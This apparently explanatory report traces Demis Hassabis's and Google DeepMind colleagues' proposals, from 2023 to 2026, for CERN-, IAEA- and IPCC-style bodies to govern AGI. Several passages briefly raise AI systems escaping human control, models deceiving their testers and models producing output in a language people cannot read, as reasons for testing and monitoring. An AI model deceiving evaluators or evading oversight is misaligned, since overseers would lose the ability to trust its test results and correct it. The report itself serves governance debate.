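# Google DeepMind leaders' proposals for international AGI institutions modelled on CERN, the IAEA and the IPCC

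## Who made these proposals, and what do CERN, the IAEA and the IPCC stand for in them?

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence laboratory of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the laboratory and ran it until August 2026, has argued since 2023 that the most advanced AI needs international institutions. He and his colleagues have pointed to three models: CERN, the European physics laboratory; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments. In July 2026 Hassabis published a more detailed plan for a different kind of institution, a standards body that the United States would set up and the AI industry would mostly fund.

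### The laboratory and its co-founder

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. At the sale, Hassabis obtained a pledge that Google would never use DeepMind's AI for military purposes. According to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, a *TIME* interview by Perrigo (2025), the pledge is no longer in force, and Google now sells AI services to militaries including those of the United States and Israel.

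For nine years Google had two AI research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain. It merged them in April 2023 under the name Google DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. Hassabis (2023) wrote in his message to staff, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, that building more general AI "safely and responsibly" would take greater speed and simpler decision-making. Google DeepMind builds Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and the AI features in its search engine.

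Hassabis has a doctorate in neuroscience and describes himself as a scientist first and an entrepreneur second. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. He also leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over daily management as a senior vice president reporting to Sundar Pichai, the head of Google and Alphabet. In their messages to staff, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis present the change as a way to free Hassabis for the larger questions about AGI. Press coverage dwelt on the company's difficulties. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from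 Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported for *Fortune* that Google's next flagship model was months late and that the laboratory had just lost one leading researcher to OpenAI and another to Anthropic. The two accounts are compatible. Hassabis made most of his proposals while running a company that the proposed institutions would have had to oversee, and he still argues for them now that he no longer runs it.

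### AGI, frontier models and compute

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, which is Hassabis's definition. The test he gave Perrigo was whether a system could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had. The system would also have to think of mathematical conjectures worth proving, not just prove them. Other people in the industry use the term for a system that does economically valuable work better or more cheaply than a person, and Hassabis complained that some have weakened the definition, in part to raise money.

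The definition of AGI affects how much time there is to build an institution. In April 2025 Hassabis said AGI was perhaps five to ten years away. By July 2026 he thought it was probably "only a few short years away", as he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the essay that sets out his plan for a standards body. Under a looser definition, AGI would arrive even sooner.

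A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier lab is a company that builds such models, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Hassabis uses both terms more strictly in the 2026 framework (the July essay), where a model would count as "frontier" if it passed certain thresholds on tests that the new standards body would choose and update.

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Perrigo notes that only a few technology giants, including Google, have as much compute as AGI is likely to need. A public laboratory would have to buy or borrow compute on the same scale.

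### The three model institutions

CERN is a physics laboratory on the French-Swiss border near Geneva. European science had fallen behind by the end of the Second World War, and Niels Bohr and other leading scientists lobbied governments for a shared laboratory, which was founded in 1954. CERN does fundamental research, according to its *Our Mission*, and provides particle accelerators that physicists from many countries use. Building the largest of these, the Large Hadron Collider, took a decade and more than 10,000 scientists and engineers. Governments pay for CERN and run it through a council of two delegates from each member state, which makes all the important decisions, according to CERN's *Who we are*. Slovenia became the 25th member in June 2025, according to CERN (2025).

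Governments set up the IAEA in 1957 because they wanted the benefits of nuclear energy without the spread of nuclear weapons. Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses, a system the agency calls safeguards. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty voluntarily accept inspection of selected facilities. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites.

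The IPCC gives governments regular assessments of climate science. It does not run laboratories or carry out inspections. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set it up in 1988, and it has 195 member states. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to write the reports, thousands of other experts review the drafts, and the reports use an agreed vocabulary to state how certain each finding is. The IPCC (2024) stresses that it assesses published research but does none of its own, and that it does not tell policymakers what to do.

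Each institution stands for one function in the proposals:

- CERN stands for doing research together. A "CERN for AGI" would be an international collaboration that carries out safety research, or even the last steps towards AGI itself.
- The IAEA stands for checking on others. An IAEA-style body would monitor or audit AI projects. This is a form of verification, the general term for ways in which one party can check that another is keeping an agreement.
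- The IPCC stands for agreeing on the evidence. An IPCC-style panel would assess published research on AI for governments and would regulate nobody.

These functions place very different demands on the countries and companies that take part. An assessment panel needs experts' time and a modest budget. A joint laboratory needs a lot of money and compute, and can study the best models only if private companies share them. Inspection is the most demanding, because states and companies must let outsiders look at work they would rather keep secret and accept some consequence if the inspectors find a breach. A government could therefore consistently back an IPCC for AI and reject an IAEA for AI, so a person's support for "international cooperation on AI" is little evidence of which of the three they have in mind.

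### Why anyone would want such bodies for AI

The proposals respond to risks that cross borders. Hassabis told Perrigo that two worry him most. The first is misuse, in which anyone from individuals to what he called rogue nations could use a system that can find cures to find toxins. The second is loss of control over systems that become more autonomous and begin to improve themselves. In both cases, he argued, where a system is built hardly matters, because it can spread around the world and affect people everywhere. This is clearest with open-source models, which anyone can use for any purpose once they are released. A country with strict rules for its own laboratories is therefore still exposed to models from elsewhere. In the 2026 framework, Hassabis counts cybersecurity among the dangers that have already arrived and says that nuclear and biological threats may soon follow.

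Competition makes matters worse. Suppose two labs each have a new model almost ready, and thorough safety testing would take three months. If both test, neither falls behind, but if only one does, the other reaches customers first. Each lab then does better by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does, so they may both release poorly tested models even though both would have preferred that everyone test. Hassabis spoke of a "race to the bottom" among the top labs in a conversation Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in June 2026, and in his July essay he described a race that is both commercial and geopolitical. States face the same problem if each fears that the other will reach AGI first.

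Google is under this pressure too. In the same message in which he gave Hassabis time to think about the future of AGI, Pichai told staff that the company had to speed up its AI work.

One way out of such a trap is a conditional offer, a statement that one would do something if all competitors did the same. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the journalist Emily Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing. He answered "I think so," according to the newsletter writer Robert Wright, who is quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Such an offer requires nothing of the person making it until the condition is met, and that can happen only if each company can tell whether the others have really stopped. This is why there is interest in an inspector that all of them trust.

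A government can force labs in its own territory to test their models and can bar foreign models that fail from its market, but it cannot bind a lab that works in another country and sells elsewhere. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, points out that most leading labs are in the United States and China, whose rivalry is itself a reason to hurry. An agreement without either of them would leave much of frontier AI development uncovered.

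The strength of this case depends first on how large the risks are. Hassabis told Perrigo that the risk of AI systems escaping human control is unknown, that distinguished scientists disagree about it, and that control might prove easier than the pessimists expect. He still thinks the risk is significant enough to warrant careful research ahead of time. This uncertainty is a good reason for joint research and for a panel that assesses the evidence, but a weaker reason for intrusive inspection, which governments are unlikely to accept for a danger they doubt.

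States might not cooperate even if they agreed about the danger, and Hassabis's own favourite comparison, climate, weakens his case. After the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the communiqué, he said that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that such agreement was getting harder. "Just look at climate," he said, as Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reported. Two months later he told Perrigo that he did not expect collective action on climate to come quickly enough to matter. The IPCC has been producing climate assessments since 1988. If Hassabis is right, decades of agreed evidence have not been enough to make governments act together, and an IPCC for AI could do its job well without changing the race.

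Chatham House adds that starting an international body is arguably harder now than just after the Second World War, and that no existing institution is a perfect match for AI. Some harms appear only when someone uses a particular application, so national and local rules would still be necessary whatever governments built internationally.

### Main events, 2023 to 2026

Some of the public steps below resemble things that Hassabis had asked for. Their order alone is no evidence that he brought them about.

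- 20 April 2023: Google merges DeepMind and Google Brain into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- May 2024: South Korea hosts the follow-up summit in Seoul. Around this time Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada have AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.
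- October 2024: Hassabis shares the Nobel Prize in chemistry.
- February 2025: The United States and Britain decline to sign the communiqué of the Paris summit.
- August 2025: The United Nations General Assembly sets up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.
- January 2026: Hassabis says in Davos that he would favour a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing.
- 14 July 2026: Hassabis publishes the 2026 framework. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the new body would screen the most advanced models and could coordinate a slowdown across the industry.
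- 5 August 2026: Hassabis becomes chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and Kavukcuoglu takes over daily management.
- 14 August 2026: Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026) reports that Hassabis is using the change of role to press for independent oversight of the most powerful models, and that he has discussed the plan with the leaders of other AI labs.
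- 14 October 2026: Hassabis, now speaking as chair, calls for a balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026).

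## What did Hassabis and his colleagues say, and how did it change?

Hassabis has argued for new institutions in brief remarks in newspaper interviews, on podcasts and at conferences. In 2023 he wanted to start with an IPCC for AI, and he also wanted a CERN for safety research. By early 2025 he was proposing a body like the United Nations instead of the IPCC, and he wanted the CERN to carry out the last steps towards AGI. In 2026 he still talked about a CERN, but more as something he had hoped for than as something governments might soon set up.

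### The plan he says he always had

By his account, Hassabis has long wanted researchers to work together on the final stage of developing AGI. When he pitched DeepMind to venture capitalists in 2010, the business plan had two steps: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. He recalled the pitch in his conversation at Stanford Graduate School of Business and said that the "broad arcs" of the plan had gone "unbelievably well". But researchers have not come together to finish the first step, as he had expected they would. He said in January 2026 that it was always his dream that they would collaborate "in a scientific way" as AGI came close.

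He had talked about something similar before Google merged its two AI laboratories in 2023. He described a grey zone shortly before AGI, when things would start to feel strange, and suggested that it might then be time to pause. He did not make clear whether he meant a pause by DeepMind alone or by the whole field.

Hassabis explained the reasoning behind the plan in a discussion at Davos in January 2026, and Gee (2026) published a transcript in *Letters #314/315*. He was sure that people could solve the technical problem of making AGI safe if they had enough time and focus and "all the best minds collaborating on it", but thought this would be much harder if separate projects raced each other. On this view, much of the danger comes from how people organise the work, and a joint laboratory would address that directly.

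How much such a laboratory would help depends on how hard it is to control advanced AI. If it turns out to be easy, which Hassabis has said is possible, competing labs could manage it on their own. If no group of scientists could solve the problem in the time available, bringing them together would not be enough. The case for a CERN is strongest between these extremes, when scientists can solve the problem but not quickly.

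Somebody also has to decide when the final stage has begun. Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, are both well informed and largely agree about the risks, but they might still have started the joint project years apart. When they shared a stage in Paris in February 2025, Amodei guessed that AI would match a Nobel laureate across many fields in 2026 or 2027, while Hassabis gave AGI perhaps a 50% chance within five years. Both more or less kept to their forecasts when they met again at Davos a year later.

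### October 2023: an IPCC first

The *Guardian* published Dan Milmo's interview with Hassabis on 24 October 2023, about a week before the summit at Bletchley Park. Hassabis wanted the world to take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*, he complained that governments had taken too long to coordinate a response to climate change and said the world must not delay in the same way with AI. He said the first step should be a body very similar to the IPCC. He also wanted a CERN for AI safety and an equivalent of the IAEA.

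Starting with a panel, the least demanding of the three institutions, makes some sense because it could help prepare for the other two. Inspectors need to know which of a model's abilities are dangerous and how to test for them, and that knowledge might come from an assessment panel or a safety laboratory.

Going step by step is slow, and Hassabis thought human-level AI was close. In the same interview, he warned against delay. If governments waited for the panel's report before agreeing on a laboratory, and for the laboratory's results before agreeing on inspections, AGI might be built before inspections began.

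At this point, the proposed counterpart to CERN was an international laboratory that would have studied how to make AI models safe. Companies could have gone on building their own models. Google might have had to share knowledge, and perhaps access to its models, but it would have kept its main project.

Others had already made the comparison with the IPCC. IBTimes UK notes that Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later Inflection, another AI company, had recently called for an IPCC-like body to monitor AI. So had Eric Schmidt, a former Google executive. Google DeepMind researchers had also helped write a paper on possible international institutions earlier that year. Hassabis was joining a discussion that people close to him had begun, and he brought the authority of running a leading lab.

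### 2024: a CERN for the last years of the project

On Google DeepMind's podcast in 2024, Hassabis said he still thought a CERN for AI was the best path for the final few years of the AGI project. A year earlier he had spoken of a CERN for AI safety. The purpose was still safety, but the laboratory's task was now the last stretch of building AGI.

He argued that there are safe and unsafe ways to design an AGI, and that countries should cooperate to find safe designs, ideally ones that scientists can prove to be safe. After that, different people and countries could have their own AGIs, which he preferred to a single system for the whole world. The joint project would therefore be temporary. This makes it easier for a government to accept, since no country would have to depend permanently on a machine that others partly control. But somebody would then have to make sure that everyone who built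 an AGI kept to the safe designs, which a research laboratory has no way of doing.

In the same conversation Hassabis explained why the last stage worried him. He thought that isolating a system and taking ordinary security measures might be good enough for models before AGI, but nobody yet knows how to contain one that is smarter than the people guarding it. He hoped there would be better ideas by then, perhaps using AI tools to monitor the next generation of systems.

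He was more relaxed about ordinary regulation. He pointed out that rules written five years earlier would have dealt with a completely different kind of AI, and that in another five years the greatest risks might be different again. For now, he favoured updating the existing rules in fields such as health and transport, and having experts test the frontier models. Regulation of the frontier itself might make sense in a couple of years, once the dangers were clearer. He also said that good tests for dangerous abilities were still missing. He wanted to test for deception first, because a model that can deceive its testers makes the results of every other test unreliable.

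Governments could adopt light rules now and form a grand collaboration later, but only if they had time to prepare the collaboration. CERN's largest machine took a decade to build, and Hassabis said on the podcast that he would not be surprised if AGI came within the next decade. Governments that waited for clarity before starting on a CERN for AI could easily have started too late. An inspector modelled on the IAEA would have had a more immediate problem, because in 2024 it would have lacked the tests it was supposed to apply.

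### February 2025: a CERN, an IAEA and a "technical UN"

Hassabis had an audience of governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris, but it was a bad time to propose international cooperation. On 11 February the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The next day an interviewer asked Hassabis how he felt about AGI arriving when countries were cooperating so little.

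Hassabis thought that governments had not yet understood what was at stake, and that once they did, there would be a better basis for working together. He hoped for a "CERN for AGI", which he described as "an international research collaboration on the last few steps towards building the first AGIs".

The IAEA came up later, when the interviewer asked both men whether they worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Hassabis said he worried about that kind of thing all the time. He said the people leading AI probably had too much responsibility, which was why he and others were calling for new institutions. He wanted an equivalent of the IAEA to monitor projects and distinguish the sensible ones from the riskier ones. He added that ideally something like the UN would govern AI, but that this did not "seem very possible" because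 geopolitics was so complicated.

Hassabis described the same three parts more fully in a statement that NDTV's *Google DeepMind CEO On What Keeps Him Up At Night* (2025) also dates to February, without naming the occasion. The CERN for AGI would be a high-end research collaboration at the frontier, meant to make AGI as safe as possible. It would need to be paired with an institute like the IAEA, "to monitor unsafe projects and sort of deal with those". He also wanted a "supervening body" above both that involved many countries, "a technical UN".

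This is the most ambitious version of the proposal. These three bodies depend on each other, whereas the three proposed in 2023 could have been set up at different times and worked separately. If the best scientists are finishing AGI in one joint laboratory, the main danger comes from people who try to build it elsewhere, and the inspectors have to look for them. Finding such a project is no use unless somebody can stop it, which is presumably what Hassabis meant by dealing with it. Stopping a project in a country that wants it to continue takes political authority, which an organisation of many states might have.

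An IPCC-style panel has no such authority, so the third body proposed in 2025 differs substantially from the one proposed in 2023. Governments can take part in a panel and ignore its reports. A UN for AI would have to make decisions that bind them, or at least put them under pressure, and Hassabis did not explain how it would vote or what it could do to a large country that refused to comply. He also asked for it the same month he told the audience in Paris that it was hardly possible.

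Axios also interviewed Hassabis during the Paris summit and concluded that he had no specific recipe for creating international cooperation. He named institutions he admired but said little about how to get governments to agree to new ones. He did say that governments, companies, academics and civil society would all have to take part, because the matter was "too important for it only to be one set of people working on this".

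Amodei was less confident that argument would bring understanding. He thought it would take evidence perhaps ten times stronger than what existed, and he hoped that, if the danger was real, researchers could produce that evidence in the laboratory before a disaster did. The interviewer had asked what gave anyone hope that countries would act before a disaster forced them to, given that the UN was created after a world war and the League of Nations, created after the previous one, had not worked.

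She also asked whether a few leading developers could still agree on terms among themselves, now that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how quickly others could catch up. Hassabis replied that DeepSeek's progress showed the need for international dialogue. It does, but it also makes that dialogue harder, because each new lab near the frontier also has to agree.

### The rest of 2025: standards, and no named models

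In his April interview with Perrigo, Hassabis said international standards and cooperation were what kept him up at night. He wanted standards for how developers design and build AI systems, what goals they give them, and how people deploy and use them. He wanted cooperation between companies and between researchers as well as between countries. He did not mention CERN, the IAEA or the IPCC.

In June he told the South by Southwest festival in London that the world needed more international cooperation on regulating AI but that it was "difficult" to achieve "in today's geopolitical context", as Geo News' *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* reported. He was answering different questions, and the CERN proposal reappeared the following January, so these remarks don't show that he had dropped the three models. Still, common standards are a smaller request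 than new institutions, because governments can agree on a standard and each apply it themselves.

### What Legg and Ibrahim said

Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, said in Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) that AGI would be "a very powerful technology, and it can and should be regulated". He was speaking in April 2025, when Google DeepMind published a long paper on preparing for AGI. He presented the paper as a starting point for conversation, and rejected both the idea that one simple measure would make everything fine and the idea that nothing could be done.

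Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed a statement in 2023 that the world should treat the risk of human extinction from AI as seriously as nuclear war. Asked in the summer of 2026 how likely she thought extinction was, she said "It's not zero", according to Fortune (2026).

Neither remark endorses a CERN, an IAEA or an IPCC for AI. Legg's remark would fit a purely national regulator equally well. Ibrahim's comparison with nuclear war is about how seriously to take the danger, and someone who accepts the comparison could still think nuclear inspection is a poor model for software.

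### January 2026: "always my dream"

Hassabis spoke about international cooperation at least twice at Davos in January 2026. The first was in the discussion with Amodei, which Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) dates to 20 January. The second was in the Bloomberg interview with Emily Chang the same week, when he made his conditional offer of a pause.

Speaking alongside Amodei, Hassabis asked for fairly little. He said minimum safety standards for deploying AI were "vitally needed". He added that a slightly slower pace might also be good, so that society could get this right, but that it would take some coordination. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, brought up the idea of a CERN-like organisation and called it "a million years from where we are in the real world".

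Amodei would also have liked more time, telling Hassabis, "I prefer your timelines." But he did not expect to get it from an agreement with China, because each side would find it very hard to verify that the other was slowing down. Instead, he wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China. If China didn't have the chips, he argued, the race would be mainly between companies like his and Hassabis's, and he was confident that the two of them could work something out.

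Hassabis gave Chang nearly the opposite answer. He said a pause needed international collaboration because if one company, one nation "or even the West" stopped, "it's no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. Amodei would hold China back first, to make cooperation among Western labs possible, whereas Hassabis thinks such cooperation achieves little if China is left out.

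Amodei's position depends on chip controls that keep Chinese labs well behind, but Minton Beddoes pointed out that the US government was selling China chips. Hassabis was relying on an agreement, though he thought one unlikely. "International cooperation is a little bit tricky at the moment," he told Chang. His framework of July 2026 would begin with the United States and leave the rest of the world for later, which is hard to reconcile with what he said in January about the West acting alone.

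In the same answer to Chang, reprinted in *Hassabis on the future of AI*, he returned to the CERN idea. He said collaboration near the threshold of AGI was "always my dream", and connected it with an "international CERN equivalent" where the world's best minds would take the final steps "in a very rigorous scientific way". He also gave the project the new task of deciding what people want from AGI and how to use it for everyone's benefit. Philosophers, social scientists and economists would work on this alongside the technologists.

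Deciding what AGI is for is a political task, closer to the work of the "technical UN" that Hassabis had proposed a year before than to that of a laboratory. CERN's member states run it through a council, but they do not ask its physicists to decide what society should do with its discoveries. Hassabis did not say who would choose the philosophers, or what would happen if governments disliked their conclusions.

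Hassabis's tone had also changed. In February 2025 he had said "I would advocate for" a CERN-style laboratory. Now he called it a dream and something he "sometimes" talked about. He had not given up the idea, since he added that international cooperation would have to change if the world wanted a rigorous scientific approach to the final steps to AGI. But he described the obstacles to the laboratory rather than how to set it up.

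### Spring 2026: one actor among several

By April, Hassabis sounded as if he had made his plan for a field with fewer competitors. In remarks that Fortune (2026) published, he described a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI safely "over the line for humanity" was much bigger than the commercial race. He said he would try, but "We're only one actor in this now", alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese labs. He still wanted more international coordination, "ideally", but again called it very hard given the geopolitical situation. In an interview that spring with the video journalist Cleo Abram, he said he would have wanted a CERN in an ideal world.

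Hassabis's own company had helped to make the field what it was. At Davos he had talked with some pride about bringing "intensity, focus, and startup mentality" back to Google DeepMind so that its models would return to the top of the rankings. Minton Beddoes closed his session with Amodei by telling them that they could do something about the pace themselves, and neither replied.

DeepMind's early plan assumed that a fairly small number of scientists would recognise the moment and come together. Once the field came to involve half a dozen companies, several under heavy commercial pressure, and two rival governments, no small group could make that decision any more. More competitors also strengthen the case for coordination, so Hassabis had good reason to keep asking for it even as he became less hopeful.

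In May, Hassabis said in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that he was discussing possible safety measures with the leaders of other top labs, though he would not give any details. He said that safety work had to speed up and that it was a good moment to "strike while the iron is hot". He also said the leading labs were all working on systems that could speed up their own development.

Talks between chief executives can begin without a treaty, and they include the people who decide when a model is ready. But they leave out governments, academics and civil society, and Hassabis had said in Paris that all three must have a part. Two months later, in the July 2026 framework, he gave one government a role by asking the United States to set up a standards body.

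## How concrete were the proposals before July 2026?

Before July 2026, Hassabis had said what each of his proposed institutions was for but very little about how any of them would work. "International Institutions for Advanced AI", a research paper from July 2023, contained the most detailed design from Google DeepMind. It described four possible institutions and acknowledged the difficulties, but it too left most practical choices to governments.

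### Eight questions for a new institution

Anyone who designs an international body has to answer at least eight questions:

1. Task: what does it do?
2. Members: who belongs to it, and how do they make decisions?
3. Legal basis: does it rest on a treaty, a national law or a voluntary agreement?
4. Funding: who pays?
5. Powers: what can it make others do?
6. Trigger: what event or measurement makes it act?
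7. Compliance: how does it find out whether others are keeping the rules?
8. Existing labs: what happens to the companies that already do this work?

CERN has an answer to each of these questions. As Chatham House explains, it has a clear task, public funding and a legal basis in a convention between its member states, each of which has one vote in a council that decides by simple majority. It needs neither a trigger nor inspectors because it has no power over other laboratories. It gave existing physicists a shared facility without putting them out of work.

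Somebody who proposes a CERN for AI might mean to copy all of CERN's governance, including its rule of one vote per member state, but it is hard to imagine the United States accepting the same vote as Slovenia over the last steps towards AGI. Hassabis did not want people to take his comparisons so literally. He told The Guardian in October 2023 that none of the regulatory analogies for AI was "directly applicable", though existing institutions could offer "valuable lessons". If so, copying the statutes of CERN or the IAEA would not fill the gaps in his proposals.

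### What Hassabis had answered by June 2026

The table shows how far he answered the eight questions in his interviews and talks from October 2023 to June 2026. "Given" means a government could accept or reject the answer as it stands. "Hinted at" means he suggested a general approach but left the main choice open.

| Question | IPCC-style panel | CERN for AI | IAEA-style body |
|---|---|---|---|
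| Task | Given: report on the science | Given: safety research in 2023, later the last steps to AGI | Given: audit projects and test models |
| Members | Absent | Hinted at: the world's best scientists, no countries named | Hinted at: leading research countries, through their safety institutes |
| Legal basis | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Funding | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Powers | Hinted at: publish reports | Absent | Hinted at: certify models and "deal with" unsafe projects |
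| Trigger | Absent | Hinted at: the last few years before AGI | Hinted at: bad results on a test, such as one for deception |
| Compliance | Absent | Absent | Hinted at: government institutes test the models |
| Existing labs | Absent | Hinted at: specialised AI goes ahead while AGI waits | Hinted at: labs carry on under minimum standards |

Half of the 24 answers are missing, and he was clear only about the three institutions' tasks. Some of the gaps matter little, since a panel that only writes reports has no rules to enforce. The table leaves out the "technical UN" because he said so little about it.

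Most of the answers in the last column come from one interview, 20VC's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026), which the venture capital podcast released on 7 April. The host, Harry Stebbings, asked Hassabis what he would do with a magic wand that worked only on AI safety. According to the transcript on Versolexis, he chose an international body "maybe similar to the atomic agency". AI safety institutes like Britain's would do the technical work and feed their results into it, and governments would have the final say. Researchers would help decide which tests mattered. Hassabis wanted one test for deception and another for models that produce output in a machine language people cannot read.

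A model that passed would get something like a Kitemark, the British quality mark for products, so that companies and consumers could safely build on it. Hassabis had used the same comparison in 2023, when he imagined a set of 1,000 or even 10,000 tests.

Hassabis had described nothing this detailed before, but the procedure resembles product certification more than nuclear inspection. Nuclear inspectors look for what a state may be hiding, whereas certification covers only the models that companies hand over. If customers insist on certified models, labs have a reason to take part, but a lab could still keep a dangerous, untested model for its own use. Hassabis did not say whether a company could still sell a model that had failed, or what would happen to one that refused the tests.

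At Stanford the following month, in a conversation the Graduate School of Business later published, he brought up a magic wand himself, and this time he wished for a CERN. He said he would have liked to build AGI in a research facility where the best scientists criticised each other's ideas and tested each step. AGI might then have taken ten years longer, but in the meantime researchers could have turned parts of the work into specialised systems like AlphaFold, so patients could have benefited from AI before AGI arrived.

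That was the closest he came to saying what a CERN for AGI would mean for existing companies. There would be useful specialised AI, but no race to build general AI. He was describing a lost opportunity, though. Language models had worked far better than he expected, chatbots had made them commercially valuable, and the race followed.

For the present, Hassabis wanted regulation that was "light, fleet-footed" and drew on what the leading labs were seeing. He said he was not being more specific because the science was so unsettled that leading scientists would not agree even on a short list of checks. This is a problem for the plan he had described in April, which relied on researchers to help choose the tests. If they disagree, somebody has to decide for them, and the questions about members and powers are meant to settle who that is. He told the Stanford audience that he had some ideas and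 would probably talk about them later in the year.

### The 2023 paper and its authors

Researchers at his company had gone into much more detail three years earlier. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) started with the jobs an international body might have to do, then looked for organisations that already did something similar.

Three of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind: Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe. Ho was on its AGI Strategy and Governance Team, according to a summary Ho wrote for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (Ho, 2023). Hassabis was not an author. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto was also an OpenAI contractor. The others were Robert Trager and Duncan Snidal of Oxford, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Allison Carnegie of Columbia, Rumman Chowdhury of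 Harvard and Margaret Levi of Stanford.

Google DeepMind published a post about the paper on its website, *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, in which Ho (2023) called it "our latest paper". The authors thank Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, for his input, along with people outside the company such as Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. This suggests that the company was happy to be associated with the work, but it does not show that the paper is company policy. Most of the authors worked elsewhere, they do not claim that their set of institutions is the most promising one, and they make no commitments on Google's behalf.

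"International Institutions for Advanced AI", a 2023 paper, lists eight functions that international institutions could perform. Four concern science and technology: researching safety, building agreement on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving more people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips.

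They then judged how far each function would serve four aims: spreading the benefits of AI, harmonising regulation, making AI safe, and reducing the dangers of rivalry between states. Setting standards got a clear "yes" for safety. Joint development of frontier AI, the function closest to the CERN for AGI that Hassabis later proposed, got at most a "maybe" for any of the four aims. Safety research also got only a "maybe" for safety, largely because they were unsure that an international project was the best place to do it.

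### Four possible institutions

A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to establish what is known scientifically about the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. Its precedents are the IPCC, the equivalent panel for biodiversity, and the panel that assesses damage to the ozone layer. The proposal's first stated concern was that the Commission would have too little to assess. For the IPCC's latest assessment at the time, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers. Research on those risks of AI was scarce by comparison, so the Commission might have to encourage more by running workshops and publishing research agendas.

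Ho and colleagues also worried that if governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, some might send people to defend national interests. Climate science is established enough to resist such political pressure, but the study of AI risk was not. Broad representation would make the Commission more legitimate, but might make it harder to choose people who understood the newest systems. They thought a Commission was worth attempting in most circumstances, but suspected that a smaller and less official panel might keep up better.

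The second institution, an Advanced AI Governance Organisation, would set international standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. The authors describe several levels of monitoring. At the mildest level, governments report on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, go further and check whether countries adopt good regulations, and sometimes whether they enforce them. The most intrusive level would be to detect and inspect large data centres, which the authors compare in part to IAEA safeguards. The authors expect agreement to get harder with each level.

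Aviation was also a model for getting countries to join. States bar flights from places without ICAO certification, and they could likewise refuse AI from countries the new organisation had not certified. Access to advanced AI or to compute could be another reward for membership. But a state might stay out of a serious agreement because it feared rivals would cheat in secret, or inspectors would learn its own secrets. According to the paper, negotiations over verification often fail, as they did for biological weapons.

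Another problem was that international standards take years to agree, while models at the frontier one year were outdated and widely available the next. The paper cites estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1 million four years later. An agency that monitored only the biggest training projects would soon miss models as capable as those it was set up to monitor.

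A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and share it with countries that might otherwise go without. It would be a partnership between governments and companies, like Gavi, which helps poorer countries get vaccines. More speculatively, Ho and colleagues suggested that it could offer its technology to countries that accepted strict rules, and make it less dangerous for any one state to fall behind in AI. They also cited the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank as a precedent, since it too gives an international organisation control of a sensitive resource.

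"International Institutions for Advanced AI" raises doubts about whether its proposed Frontier AI Collaborative would work well as development aid. Many countries lack the education, infrastructure and businesses to make use of advanced AI, and other aid projects might do more good for the same money. More powerful systems could do more for international stability, but they could also do more harm if they leaked. The Collaborative might have to exclude states that were likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, though these may be the states that others most want under common rules.

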